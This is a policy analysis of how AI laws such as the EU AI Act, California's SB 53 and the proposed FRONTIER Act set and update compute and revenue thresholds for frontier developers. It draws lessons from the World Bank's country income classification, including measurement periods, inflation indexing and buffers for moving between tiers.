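The EU guidelines treat a model as the same model throughout its life, so the developer must keep adding to its compute total even after release. They also specify in more detail than SB 53 what counts toward that total.

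| Use of computing power | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating training data that isn't public | Counts, including discarded data | Not mentioned |
| Training other models whose weights go into the new one | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Training the teacher model used for distillation | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
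| Safety tests and other evaluations | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Research that helps only by teaching the staff something | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |

For example, if a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the computation for all 100. If a developer merges two models that each took 6 × 10^24 operations, the merged model's count starts at 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold, although neither original model was.

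Leaving out safety tests is sensible, because counting them would give developers a reason to test less. It is harder to defend leaving out the teacher model, which simplifies the calculation, especially when the teacher belongs to another company, but lets capable distilled models stay below the threshold.

### Modifying another company's model

A start-up might fine-tune an open-weight model that another company trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Under SB 53, the result seems to be a frontier model, because the law counts the original training run. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power. The start-up used only a little, so on the most natural reading it isn't a frontier developer, even though it has a frontier model.

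The FRONTIER Act is less clear because its definition refers to an entity that has trained a frontier model "using" enough computing power, but doesn't specify that the entity itself must have used all of it. Congress should settle this before passing the bill, since it could determine whether hundreds of small companies that adapt open models have to file reports.

Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For an original model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the cutoff is 10^25. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk.

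The Commission chose a fraction because the same amount of new training data requires more compute on a larger model. It acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications might reach a third of the original model's compute. The rule spares small companies, but removing a model's refusals can take a tiny fraction of that compute. The Commission describes the one-third rule as indicative. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could still hold a company responsible for a dangerous change that used little compute.

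### Adding affiliates' revenue

SB 53 combines a developer's revenue with that of its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. A laboratory with $40 million in sales counts as large if its parent has $9 billion. So does a laboratory that leaves all sales to a sister company with that much revenue. Morrison Foerster reports that New York also combines affiliates' revenue.

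The test depends on control, but SB 53's definition of an affiliate doesn't set a percentage of shares that counts as control. A company that owns 80% of a laboratory clearly controls it and a 5% shareholder with no special rights clearly doesn't, but a cloud company that owns 40%, appoints some of the directors and supplies all the computing power is much harder to classify. If the cloud company has high revenue, the decision about whether it controls the laboratory could determine the laboratory's tier.

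The FRONTIER Act combines affiliates' AI spending as well as their revenue. The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", or is controlled in that way. Read literally, this excludes a parent that owns a laboratory directly, so a laboratory with no sales could stay out of the large tier even if that parent earned billions. This is probably a drafting mistake, and Congress could correct it by copying SB 53's phrase "directly or indirectly".

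Adding affiliates' revenues together can also count the same money twice. Suppose a laboratory charges its sister company $200 million for access to a model, and the sister earns $350 million by selling products based on it. Their revenues add up to $550 million, which is above California's cutoff, but outside customers paid only $350 million. SB 53's definition doesn't specify whether to subtract sales within the group. National accountants avoid this problem by counting only the value added at each stage, so they don't count flour both at the mill and in the bread. Company accountants remove internal sales from a group's combined accounts, and a law could require developers to use those accounts.

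### Choosing the measurement period

California and New York use revenue from the previous calendar year. That figure is easy to check and gives each company one classification a year, but a company that passes the cutoff mid-year doesn't change tier until the following January.

The FRONTIER Act applies its test on the first day of each month, using the previous 36 months. The test is whether a developer "had gross revenues in excess of" one amount and "incurred not less than" another in AI spending during that period. This wording suggests a total for the whole period, since the bill doesn't mention averaging or using the highest year.

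A developer that spent $300 million, $350 million and $400 million on AI in three successive years would meet the large tier's $1 billion spending condition if the three years are added together ($1.05 billion), but not if they are averaged ($350 million) or only the peak year is counted ($400 million).

Monthly testing also catches new spending quickly. A developer that starts spending $100 million a month in January 2027 reaches $1 billion at the end of October and meets the condition on November 1. The bill counts spending in full when the developer incurs it, even if its accountants spread the cost over several years. If a developer buys $900 million of training chips and its accounts spread that over five years at $180 million a year, the whole $900 million still counts at once.

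But a three-year total is three times the average, so it can lag behind rapid growth. A developer that spent $500 million, $2 billion and $7 billion in successive years would have a total of $9.5 billion, below the very large tier's $10 billion threshold, even though at the latest year's rate it would spend more than $10 billion in 18 months.

### Averages and rapid growth

Averaging works well when a figure rises and falls around a stable level. If a company's revenue rises from $450 million to $540 million for one year because of a one-off contract, then returns to $450 million, a $500 million cutoff based on the latest year would put it in the higher tier for one year. Its average over the three years is $480 million, so a cutoff based on the average would keep it in the lower tier.

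Now suppose revenue over three years is $60 million, $240 million and $960 million. The average is $420 million, below the $500 million cutoff, although the latest year is almost twice the cutoff. The older years are from when the company was much smaller, so including them understates its current size instead of smoothing out noise.

The size of the error depends on the growth rate. If revenue is multiplied by g each year, the three-year average is the latest year's revenue multiplied by (1 + 1/g + 1/g²) ÷ 3. If revenue grows 5% a year, the average is about 95% of the latest figure, a difference that would rarely matter. If revenue quadruples each year, the average is only 44% of the latest figure.

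Leading AI developers can grow even faster than that. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up twelvefold from $1.4 billion a year earlier. A company whose annual revenue grew that quickly two years in a row would have a three-year average equal to 36% of its latest revenue. Averaging wouldn't change Anthropic's tier in California, since its revenue in the earlier quarter alone far exceeded the state's annual cutoff, but it could delay the classification of a smaller company growing at the same pace.

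A better revenue test would use the latest four quarters and repeat the calculation every quarter. If the company in the example earned its revenue evenly within each year, its total for the latest four quarters would pass $500 million by the middle of the third year. California's test would not count the company as over the cutoff until the start of the fourth year, and a three-year average calculated each January would not do so until at least a year later. Quarterly testing would add work for companies near the cutoff, but most businesses of that size already prepare quarterly accounts.

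SB 53's definition of a large developer doesn't say how to convert foreign revenue into dollars. A European developer with revenue of €450 million would be below California's cutoff at $1.08 per euro ($486 million) but above it at $1.15 (about $518 million). The Bank's approach would convert the latest revenue at a three-year average exchange rate, adjusted for inflation, which would reduce the effect of currency swings while still reflecting the company's growth.

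## Setting the cutoffs and updating them

Once a regulator can calculate each developer's compute or revenue, it needs a cutoff and a way to change that cutoff as AI advances. The World Bank took most of its cutoffs from old lending rules and adjusts them every year with a formula. Lawmakers regulating AI have also reused existing numbers, but they leave updates to officials or later legislation.

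### Where the cutoffs came from

The low-income cutoff began as the income limit below which countries could favour their own construction contractors. The Bank used this limit, then $250 per person, in its first *World Development Report* in 1978. The cutoff between the two middle-income groups was the income limit for 17-year loans. It seems to have first appeared in the 1983 report, and it was $1,670 for 1982 incomes.

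A paper presented to the Bank's executive directors in January 1989 introduced the high-income cutoff, setting it at $6,000 in 1987 prices to remove anomalies in the older lists of industrial and high-income economies. Fantom and Serajuddin say all three cutoffs were chosen largely for pragmatic reasons, and note that each group contained enough countries to be useful for analysis. Such reasons are good enough for a statistical table but weak grounds for deciding which companies must pay for an audit.

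The American compute cutoff goes back to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use the same number and phrase. European negotiators agreed on a cutoff of 10^25 in December 2023, when GPT-4 was one of very few models likely to exceed it.

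Both numbers are powers of ten, which are easy to remember but far apart. The Bank's current cutoffs are closer together, differing from their neighbours by factors of about three and four. A legislator who finds 10^25 too low and raises it to 10^26 exempts every model trained with compute between those two amounts. A law could instead use a number in between, such as 3 × 10^25.

Negotiations over California's SB 53 started from Anthropic's suggestion of a $100 million revenue cutoff and ended with a cutoff of $500 million. An early federal draft, the Great American AI Act, largely followed the state laws' definition of a large frontier developer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft's sponsors then replaced that approach with the FRONTIER Act's combination of revenue and spending.

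### Other ways to choose a cutoff

The simplest alternative for countries is to rank them by income and divide the list into four equal groups. Fantom and Serajuddin found this attractive for analysis because the groups would stay the same size and nobody would have to choose or update cutoffs. But a country could move up a group only if another moved down. A government that had promised voters high-income status could miss its target because another country grew faster.

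They also considered a hybrid in which the Bank would set its cutoffs at the boundaries between the four equal groups in a single year, then adjust them only for inflation. Each group would start with about 50 countries, and any number could later move up.

Martin Ravallion, an economist who worked at the Bank, proposed defining low-income countries as those too poor to end extreme poverty with their own resources. Suppose a country has two million extremely poor people, each $100 a year short of the poverty line, and its better-off residents have $10 billion in income that the government could reasonably tax. A 2% tax would close the gap. A country with six million extremely poor people, each $150 short, and only $1 billion to tax would need a 90% tax, so it could not realistically close the gap without aid. Ravallion estimated that most countries could do so on their own once their average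 income passed about $4,000 at 2005 purchasing power parities.

The table compares the cutoffs that these and other proposals would have produced for 2014 incomes. The figures are taken or calculated from Fantom and Serajuddin.

| Basis for the cutoffs | Low-income cutoff | Cutoff between the middle groups | High-income cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Bank's existing method | $1,045 | $4,125 | $12,735 |
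| Four equal groups | About $2,000 | About $7,000 | About $21,000 |
| Ability to end extreme poverty (Ravallion) | Almost $2,300 | – | – |
| $10 to $15 a day (AIDS Healthcare Foundation) | $3,650 to $5,475 | – | – |
| Five times a generous poverty line (Charles Kenny) | – | – | About $11,800 |

The AIDS Healthcare Foundation wanted a much higher low-income cutoff because some middle-income countries with many AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria patients were losing access to cheaper medicines. Its proposal and Ravallion's show how much a proposed cutoff can change with its intended use.

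Statistical clustering derives the cutoffs from the data by looking for groups whose members resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. If six countries had incomes of $1,000, $1,200, $1,500, $9,000, $10,000 and $11,000, it would put the cutoff between $1,500 and $9,000. Researchers including Lynge Nielsen, in a 2011 IMF working paper, have also considered classifying countries by poverty, inequality and human development. Fantom and Serajuddin warn that methods of this kind can move countries abruptly and for reasons that are hard to explain. The Center for Global Development's *Past Time for a More Rational Approach to Global Income Classifications* finds no obvious clusters in the distribution of country incomes, which is a more basic problem for clustering by income alone.

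Each of these methods could be adapted to AI developers:

- A ranking could cover the five developers with the largest training runs. The regulator's workload would stay steady, but a developer couldn't know its tier without knowing how much compute its rivals had used, and the sixth developer's model might be just as dangerous.
- Clustering could look for a gap between the biggest spenders and everyone else. With only a dozen or so developers, one new company could fill the gap or move it.
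- The closest equivalent to Ravallion's method would start from the harm that the tier is meant to prevent. A regulator would find the smallest training run that had produced a dangerous ability and put the cutoff somewhat below it.

A model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, came close to the last approach. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *RTFB*, the bill defined its lowest tier as systems without any capabilities likely to pose major security risks. It placed every system trained with fewer than 10^24 operations in that tier, but only as a starting point. Stating the aim separately from the number makes the number easier to correct, because officials can test whether it still serves the aim. This method seems the best of the three for a hazard-based tier, although it depends on tests good enough to detect those capabilities.

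### How the Bank updates its cutoffs

To update the cutoffs, the World Bank multiplies the previous year's rounded cutoffs by the change in the SDR deflator and rounds each result to a number ending in five. SDR stands for Special Drawing Rights, an IMF reserve asset whose value depends on a basket of currencies. Fantom and Serajuddin suggest thinking of the cutoffs as amounts fixed in that basket and converted into dollars for publication.

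Because of that conversion, the cutoffs can fall even when prices are rising. Suppose prices rise 2% in every economy in the basket, the United States has a weight of 40%, and the dollar gains 5% against the other currencies. Measured in dollars, prices rise 2% in the United States and fall about 2.9% elsewhere. The weighted average falls about 0.9%, so a $10,000 cutoff would drop to about $9,910 before rounding.

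All three cutoffs fell in July 2025. The low-income cutoff went from $1,145 to $1,135, the middle cutoff from $4,515 to $4,495, and the high-income cutoff from $14,005 to $13,935, according to the table in the World Bank's *FY26 Updated Country Income Classification for Analytical Purposes* (2025). The document's text mistakenly describes the cutoffs as having risen. The four countries that changed groups that year would also have done so under the old cutoffs. In July 2026, the cutoffs rose by 3% to 4%.

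Rounding made the 2025 changes look uneven. The low-income cutoff fell by 0.9% and the other two by 0.4% and 0.5%, but a uniform fall of 0.5% before rounding would produce all three published figures. Since each update starts from a rounded number, rounding errors carry over into the next year. An AI regulator could avoid this by calculating from unrounded figures and publishing rounded ones.

The Bank originally used American inflation to update its lending cutoffs. It switched to the SDR deflator with the 1982 data because of anomalies in the American measure. Critics have since argued that the deflator understates inflation in poorer countries. Between 2000 and 2011, the deflator raised the cutoffs by 36%, while a comparable measure of world prices rose 60%. With the world measure, the cutoffs would have been about 18% higher by 2011, and some countries would have left the low-income group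 later.

Fantom and Serajuddin compared twelve deflators. One used the average inflation of the five countries above and the five below each cutoff. It was very volatile because it depended heavily on which ten countries happened to be there, although using the countries the cutoff affects sounds fairer. Fantom and Serajuddin preferred returning to US inflation, which had been fairly stable and would be easier to explain for cutoffs set in dollars. The World Bank was still using the SDR deflator in 2025.

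### Fixed and relative cutoffs

The Bank's formula adjusts for rising prices but not for rising real incomes, so the cutoffs have fallen relative to average world income. The low-income cutoff was 16% of that average in 1982 and 10% in 2014. The cutoff between the two middle-income groups fell from 65% to 38% over the same period, and the high-income cutoff fell from 182% in 1987 to 118% in 2014. Fantom and Serajuddin calculate that if the low-income cutoff had kept its 1997 share of about 14%, it would have been about $1,500 in 2014 instead of $1,045, and about 12 more countries would have counted as low-income.

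Supporters of fixed cutoffs see this as the purpose of the system. If a country's real income doubles and it leaves the low-income group, the change in its classification reflects real progress. Cutoffs that rose with average income would hide much of that progress. They would also make comparisons over time harder, because "low-income" would describe a higher standard of living each decade.

Critics reply that the groups are becoming less useful for describing the present. The Center for Global Development cites a forecast that by 2050 the low-income group would contain at most about 7% of the world's population, and possibly nobody. The high-income group would grow from 16% of the population to between 28% and 43%, and would probably include countries with about average incomes. Ravallion compared the cutoffs to poverty lines, which governments revise as living standards and social expectations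 change.

The center's article proposes cutoffs based on the median country income, weighted by population and measured at purchasing power parity, which was about $12,000. Countries below half the median ($6,000) would be low-income, those above twice the median ($24,000) high-income, and those above five times the median ($60,000) "super-high". The low-income group would contain about a fifth of the world's people, as would the two richest groups combined. Pakistan and Ghana would be just inside the low-income group, and India and Bangladesh just above it.

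A relative cutoff can demote a country that is getting richer. Suppose a country's income grows 3% in a year, from $6,100 to $6,280, while the world median grows from $12,000 to $12,600. The low-income cutoff rises from $6,000 to $6,300, and the country drops into the low-income group.

The better approach depends on the use. A donor that wants to help people below a certain standard of living needs a fixed cutoff, because it should be able to stop helping once they have passed it. A donor that has a fixed budget and wants to help the poorest countries at any given time needs a relative one. The Bank's fixed cutoffs suit its purpose of describing development over time, but have served aid agencies less well.

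### What inflation means for training compute

The World Bank tries to keep each income cutoff constant in real terms. Regulators who set a cutoff for training compute first have to decide what to keep constant. A cutoff of 10^26 operations could represent a level of capability, a cost or a rank among the leading models, and for a fixed amount of compute these three change at different speeds and even in different directions.

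If efficiency gains cut the compute needed for a capability by two-thirds each year, a regulator who wanted to keep covering that capability would have to lower a cutoff of 10^26 to about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. But if the largest training runs grow fivefold each year, a regulator who wanted to keep covering only the leading developers would have to raise the same cutoff to 2.5 × 10^27 over that period, which is 225 times higher than the lowered cutoff.

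Both rates are reasonable, though neither is certain. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models grows fivefold a year. Its figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4, the largest known training runs of their time, imply growth of about 24-fold in a little over two years, or roughly fourfold a year. DeepSeek's two 2026 models suggest that efficiency gains cut the compute needed to between a third and a sixth of its earlier level in less than a year.

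A third rate is based on the falling price of compute. At the decline Heim and Koessler cite, a cutoff would have to rise by about 39% a year to keep covering training runs that cost the same amount. The table applies each rate to a cutoff that starts at 10^26 operations.

| What the cutoff should keep covering | Yearly change | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
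| The same capability, with slower efficiency gains | Falls to a third | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| The same capability, with faster efficiency gains | Falls to a sixth | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| Training runs of the same cost | Rises 39% | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^26 | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| The same leading developers, at Epoch AI's rate | Rises fivefold | 5 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.25 × 10^28 |

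A cutoff that stays at 10^26 won't serve any of these aims for long, and whether it should rise or fall depends on why the tier exists. If the tier requires incident reports because a model could help someone make a weapon, the cutoff should fall, since the weapon is just as dangerous when the model takes less compute to train. If the tier gives the government early warning of new abilities, the cutoff should rise, because new abilities will probably appear first in the largest models. If compute only stands in for a developer's ability to pay, the cutoff should rise slowly as a given budget buys more compute.

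A regulator could reasonably stop lowering the cutoff once the ability it is meant to control has spread widely, and work on defences against misuse instead. After three years at the faster rate, the cutoff would be 4.6 × 10^23, a level that hundreds of models had passed by 2025. By then, anyone might be able to download a model with the same ability, and regulating one more small developer would do little to keep it from people who want to misuse it. The definition of catastrophic risk in the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives partly reflects this, because it covers help with weapons only if that help is not publicly available.

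A law could also set separate cutoffs for the two uses, with a low cutoff that falls over time for incident reports and a high cutoff that rises over time for ongoing outside verification. If a single compute cutoff covered both, raising it to focus verification on the leading developers would also exempt everyone below it from incident reporting.

### Designing an automatic update

A statute could update the rising cutoff by formula, as the Bank does, so that the regulator wouldn't have to defend a new number each time. For example, it could set the cutoff at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run completed in the previous year. A formula based on actual runs would be safer than one that assumed fivefold growth, because growth could slow.

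But a single unusual run could distort this formula. Suppose the five largest runs took 5 × 10^27, 6 × 10^26, 5 × 10^26, 4 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 operations. A tenth of the largest is 5 × 10^26, so the cutoff would exclude three of the five. Setting the cutoff at a tenth of the median run instead would lower it to 5 × 10^25 and cover all five. Fantom and Serajuddin similarly found that deflators based on medians varied least from year to year.

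A falling cutoff is harder to automate because nobody publishes an agreed annual measure of training efficiency. A regulator could test new models each year for a few specific dangerous abilities and record the smallest training run that produced each one. These records would provide direct evidence for lowering the cutoff, but officials would still have to decide how far below the smallest run to set it.

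Dollar cutoffs are easier to update because price indexes already exist. SB 53's definition of a large developer has no inflation adjustment, so its $500 million cutoff will gradually become stricter. At 3% annual inflation, the cutoff would be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years. Anthropic's framework adjusts its $500 million revenue cutoff for inflation but not its $1 billion spending cutoff, and gives no reason for the difference.

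Indexing a revenue cutoff to inflation would make little difference for companies whose revenue can multiply within a year. At 3% inflation, a $500 million cutoff would rise to only $515 million in the first year. Indexing would keep slow-growing companies from moving into a higher tier, but it wouldn't keep that tier limited to the leading developers if the whole industry grew quickly.

### Who can change the cutoffs

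California's legislature kept sole power to change SB 53's cutoffs. An earlier version would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill's author removed that power to address opponents' concerns. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer by January 1, 2027, and every year after that.

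The department can recommend higher or lower cutoffs, but the legislature has to pass a bill to change them. A bill passed in the ordinary way in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. At the growth rate Epoch AI reports, the largest training runs would by then have grown fivefold since the department made its recommendation. Legislators would also have to reopen the negotiations that produced the original numbers.

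The European Commission can change the EU's cutoff without a new law. Under the AI Act, it must adopt a delegated act, a type of regulation that amends details of a law, when technological developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make a change necessary. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, can block the change by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.

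The AI Act also ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This relative standard supports the Commission in raising the cutoff as the leading models improve. It also makes it hard to justify lowering the cutoff for a small model that has gained an old but dangerous ability. Even with these powers, the Commission had not committed to an update as of April 2026.

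The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending cutoffs, but not lower them. The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives authorises the official only to "increase" each amount, and reviews, required at least every two years, must determine "whether an increase is warranted". The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan also describes a power to increase the cutoffs, so the wording is probably deliberate. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for not letting the official lower the cutoffs.

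This limit conflicts with the bill's hazard criterion, which the Under Secretary must apply while accounting for advances in algorithmic efficiency. If those advances let a developer build a dangerous model with 3 × 10^25 operations, the criterion would support a lower cutoff, but the Under Secretary has no power to set one. The bill's limits on state law could also prevent California or New York from covering that developer, which would leave the problem to Congress.

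Letting the Under Secretary raise the cutoff but not lower it could even delay justified increases. Suppose the Under Secretary raises it from 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 operations, and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 later turns out to be dangerous. The bill provides no way to lower the cutoff again, so a cautious official who foresaw this risk might refuse to raise it at all.

One reasonable argument for the limit is that a start-up can plan around 10^26 if it knows that an official can't suddenly halve the figure. Legislators may also not want an agency to extend its own authority to hundreds of companies. But Congress could protect start-ups in other ways, such as allowing reductions only for the cheapest duties, limiting each reduction to half, or requiring a year's notice.

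Increases would be fairly slow as well. Each would need a regulation, with public notice and comment, and could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. At Epoch AI's rate, the compute used in the largest training runs would more than double during those 180 days alone.

| | Who decides | Timing | Can the compute cutoff fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank income groups (for comparison) | Bank staff, using a formula | Every July | Not applicable, but income cutoffs can |
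| California SB 53 | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology | Yearly advice from 2027 | Yes |
| EU AI Act | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | When necessary | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Review at least every two years | No |
| Anthropic's framework | Not settled; a government agency would review the criteria | Review at least yearly | Not specified |

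The Bank's executive directors agreed on the method in advance, so the staff can apply it each year even when the result is unwelcome. None of the AI laws has this advantage. Under an AI law, legislators could likewise choose what the cutoff should keep covering and leave officials to calculate the number. The officials would need more discretion than the Bank's staff, because measures of AI capability are much less settled than measures of inflation.

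### The October 2026 dispute over 10^25

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to congressional offices. The next day David Sacks, a technology investor who has served as a White House adviser on AI, asked on X whether 10^25 operations still marked the frontier. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that Sacks argued the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", but that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies.

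Sacks was right that 10^25 no longer marks the frontier, since Grok 4's training run in 2025 was about 50 times as large. By Heim and Koessler's figures, the chips for a 10^25 run could cost less than $2 million by 2028. Many start-ups could afford that, so a law that used only this compute cutoff would soon cover a large number of small companies.

But Anthropic's proposal used a financial test as well as compute. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, describing the draft as a translation of the company's published framework into legislative language. The framework, released in June, also requires more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending.

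Under those conditions, a start-up that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations would be exempt if it earned $30 million from AI and spent $80 million on research. If its AI revenue grew to $600 million, the framework would cover it, but California's law would not, because the model used fewer than 10^26 operations. The lower compute cutoff therefore mostly adds companies that are already large but train smaller models. If the draft kept the framework's financial conditions, it would not cover most start-ups any time soon.

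Sacks's word "eventually" makes the objection stronger. As training gets cheaper, the 10^25 cutoff will exclude fewer companies, and coverage will depend mostly on the financial conditions. If ordinary software companies add AI to all their products, much of their revenue could count as coming from AI. An established firm with $600 million in such revenue and one modest model of its own could then have the same duties as a leading laboratory. Adjusting the $500 million cutoff for inflation would not prevent this.

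In the framework, Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might then make more sense. It also recommends reviewing the criteria at least once a year. If the aim is to cover dangerous abilities, a cutoff below the frontier is sensible. Lowering 10^26 in line with two years of efficiency gains would give roughly 10^25. Sacks and Anthropic disagreed partly about whether the cutoff should identify the leading companies or the models that could cause serious harm.

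Safety advocates attacked the draft for different reasons, arguing that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) extends the criticism to updating. It found that the draft would override state frontier laws without ever letting the Commerce Department set standards for outside evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could then strengthen the rules. Because AI can change so much in a year, that is a more serious flaw than setting the cutoff at 10^25 instead of 10^26.

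Cimino responded to four main criticisms, including one about "risk thresholds", which here meant the amounts of harm that count as catastrophic, not compute cutoffs. The draft had copied these amounts from California law. Cimino agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them and promised to revise the language on state laws. Sacks's objection to 10^25 was not among the four criticisms.

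## Moving developers between tiers

A law that sorts developers into tiers by compute or revenue also needs rules for moving them when they cross a cutoff. A developer's duties could change immediately, on a fixed date each year, or only after its compute or revenue has stayed past the cutoff for a while. The World Bank uses one set of rules for its income groups and another for its loans.

### When a country crosses a cutoff

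Fantom and Serajuddin explain that a single year's figure is enough to move a country up or down a group at each July update, because there is no "settling" period. Under its lending guidelines, however, the Bank uses a three-year period before treating a change as lasting.

Waiting before reclassifying a country matters more for lending than for statistics. A country that lost cheap credit after one good year might have to borrow on harder terms just as its income fell again, whereas a country that only changes groups in a statistical table loses nothing directly. AI tiers are more like the lending rules, because a change of tier changes what a company has to do.

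The Bank also applies its current groups to past data. Now that Viet Nam is an upper-middle-income country, the Bank's averages for that group include Viet Nam's figures from years when it was poorer. An AI regulator shouldn't treat incident statistics this way. If a developer reported ten incidents while in the lowest tier and later moved up, counting those incidents under its new tier would make the lowest tier look safer than it was.

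### Growth and remeasurement in the 2026 update

Six economies moved up in July 2026 and none moved down, but they didn't all get richer in the same way. Viet Nam's economy grew by 7% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, and its exports rose by more than 15% each year, according to the World Bank. The Philippines grew by an average of 5.8% a year over five years. Sri Lanka grew by 5% in 2025 as it recovered from its 2022 crisis, and only narrowly passed the cutoff.

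Togo moved up mainly because of an 11.7% cut in its estimated population. A cut of that size raises income per person by about 13%, since 1 ÷ 0.883 is 1.13. A country at $1,050 would rise to about $1,190, past the low-income cutoff of $1,175, without anyone earning more. Economic growth of 5.9% and exchange rate movements also helped.

Jordan's statisticians used new surveys and data sources and found that the economy was nearly 10% larger than they had thought. Jordan News' *World Bank Upgrades Jordan to Upper-Middle-Income Country Status* (2026) reports that GNI per capita rose from $4,430 to $5,260, well above the $4,635 cutoff. The Bank attributes Jordan's move to this revision, although Jordan might have moved anyway. Without a 10% upward revision, the new figure would be about $4,780, still above the cutoff. This is a rough check, because the revision may have changed the 2025 figure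 by a different amount.

Remeasurement can also move a developer to another tier. A company might find that it left a training stage out of its compute total, or a regulator might decide that a cloud company controls a laboratory and add the cloud company's revenue to the laboratory's. The developer then belongs in a higher tier, and perhaps should have been there already, even though its models are no more dangerous than before.

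Waiting three years would serve no purpose in these cases, because a waiting period filters out temporary changes and a corrected count is usually permanent. The regulator should move the developer promptly, give it time to comply, and not penalise it for the earlier period unless it underreported deliberately.

### Countries that moved back and forth

Between fiscal years 2002 and 2016, 12 economies changed income group and soon changed back, according to Fantom and Serajuddin. Hungary became high-income in 2009, dropped to upper-middle in 2014 and returned to high-income in 2016. Antigua and Barbuda changed group five times. South Sudan was first classified in 2013 and changed group in each of the next three years.

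Twelve is a small share of more than 200 economies, and some of these moves reflected real events such as conflicts or economic shocks. Fantom and Serajuddin are more concerned about moves caused only by brief swings in exchange rates. Such moves can draw sharp criticism, especially when donors change their aid as a result.

One option is a buffer, which would delay a change of group until a country has been past the cutoff for a set time or by a set margin. For example, a country might move up only after three years above the cutoff, or once its income exceeded the cutoff by a certain percentage. A buffer would give everyone early warning of a likely change, but the classification would lag behind countries' actual incomes.

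We can use their list to test two versions of the three-year buffer. The table counts how many times the 12 economies changed group, starting from each one's first group in the period. Under a buffer, an economy moves when a third yearly list in a row would have put it in a different group.

| Rule | Changes of group, fiscal years 2002 to 2016 |
|---|---|
| The Bank's rule: move up or down at once | 38 |
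| Move up after three years, down at once | 23 |
| Move up at once, down after three years | 17 |

Delaying moves down works better because most of the falls were temporary. All of the 12 economies except South Sudan ended the period in the highest group they had reached. Fantom and Serajuddin chose these economies for their instability, so they don't represent all countries. Incomes were also generally rising, but leading AI developers have been growing too, so a fall below a cutoff may often be temporary for them as well.

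### A four-year example

Suppose a frontier developer has revenues of $480 million, $520 million, $490 million and $530 million in four successive years, and the cutoff is $500 million. The table shows which tier each year's revenue would put the developer in under four rules.

| Revenue | No buffer | Enter at once, leave after three years below | Enter after three years above, leave at once | Enter above $525 million, leave below $475 million |
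|---|---|---|---|---|
| $480 million | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| $520 million | Upper | Upper | Lower | Lower |
| $490 million | Lower | Upper | Lower | Lower |
| $530 million | Upper | Upper | Lower | Upper |
| Changes of tier | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Without a buffer, the developer would have to write a safety framework, could drop it a year later, and would then have to bring it back, even if its models had not changed. If it could leave the tier only after three years below the cutoff, it would keep the framework throughout but would have one extra year of duties.

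Delaying entry produces no tier changes, but only because the developer never reaches the upper tier, even though its revenue is above the cutoff in two of the four years. The number of tier changes alone is therefore a poor measure of a rule. Averaging revenue would also reduce tier changes, but it understates the size of fast-growing companies.

The last rule uses a 5% margin on each side of the cutoff, much as the United Nations uses separate entry and exit lines for its least developed countries. A margin has an advantage over a waiting period when companies grow at very different speeds. A company growing 5% a year takes a year to get from $500 million to $525 million, while one whose revenue quadruples each year takes about 13 days. The margin delays companies that stay near the cutoff but barely affects fast-growing ones, whereas a three-year wait delays both equally.

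### Current rules for developers

None of the AI laws has an explicit buffer for moving a developer between tiers. The table compares their rules on timing, notice, challenges and exit. The New York and California entries rely on Morrison Foerster's summary, which mentions no grace period for developers that newly qualify as large.

| | EU AI Act | California and New York | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
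| When the higher tier begins | When a model meets the threshold | January, based on the previous calendar year's revenue | First day of a month, based on the previous 36 months |
| Notice to the government | Within two weeks | New York: disclosure statement every two years. California: no such statement | Disclosure statement every year |
| Time to prepare | None after the threshold is met | None mentioned | 90 days for the main duties |
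| Way to challenge the tier | Arguments filed with the notice | New York: hearing before a penalty for not filing | None |
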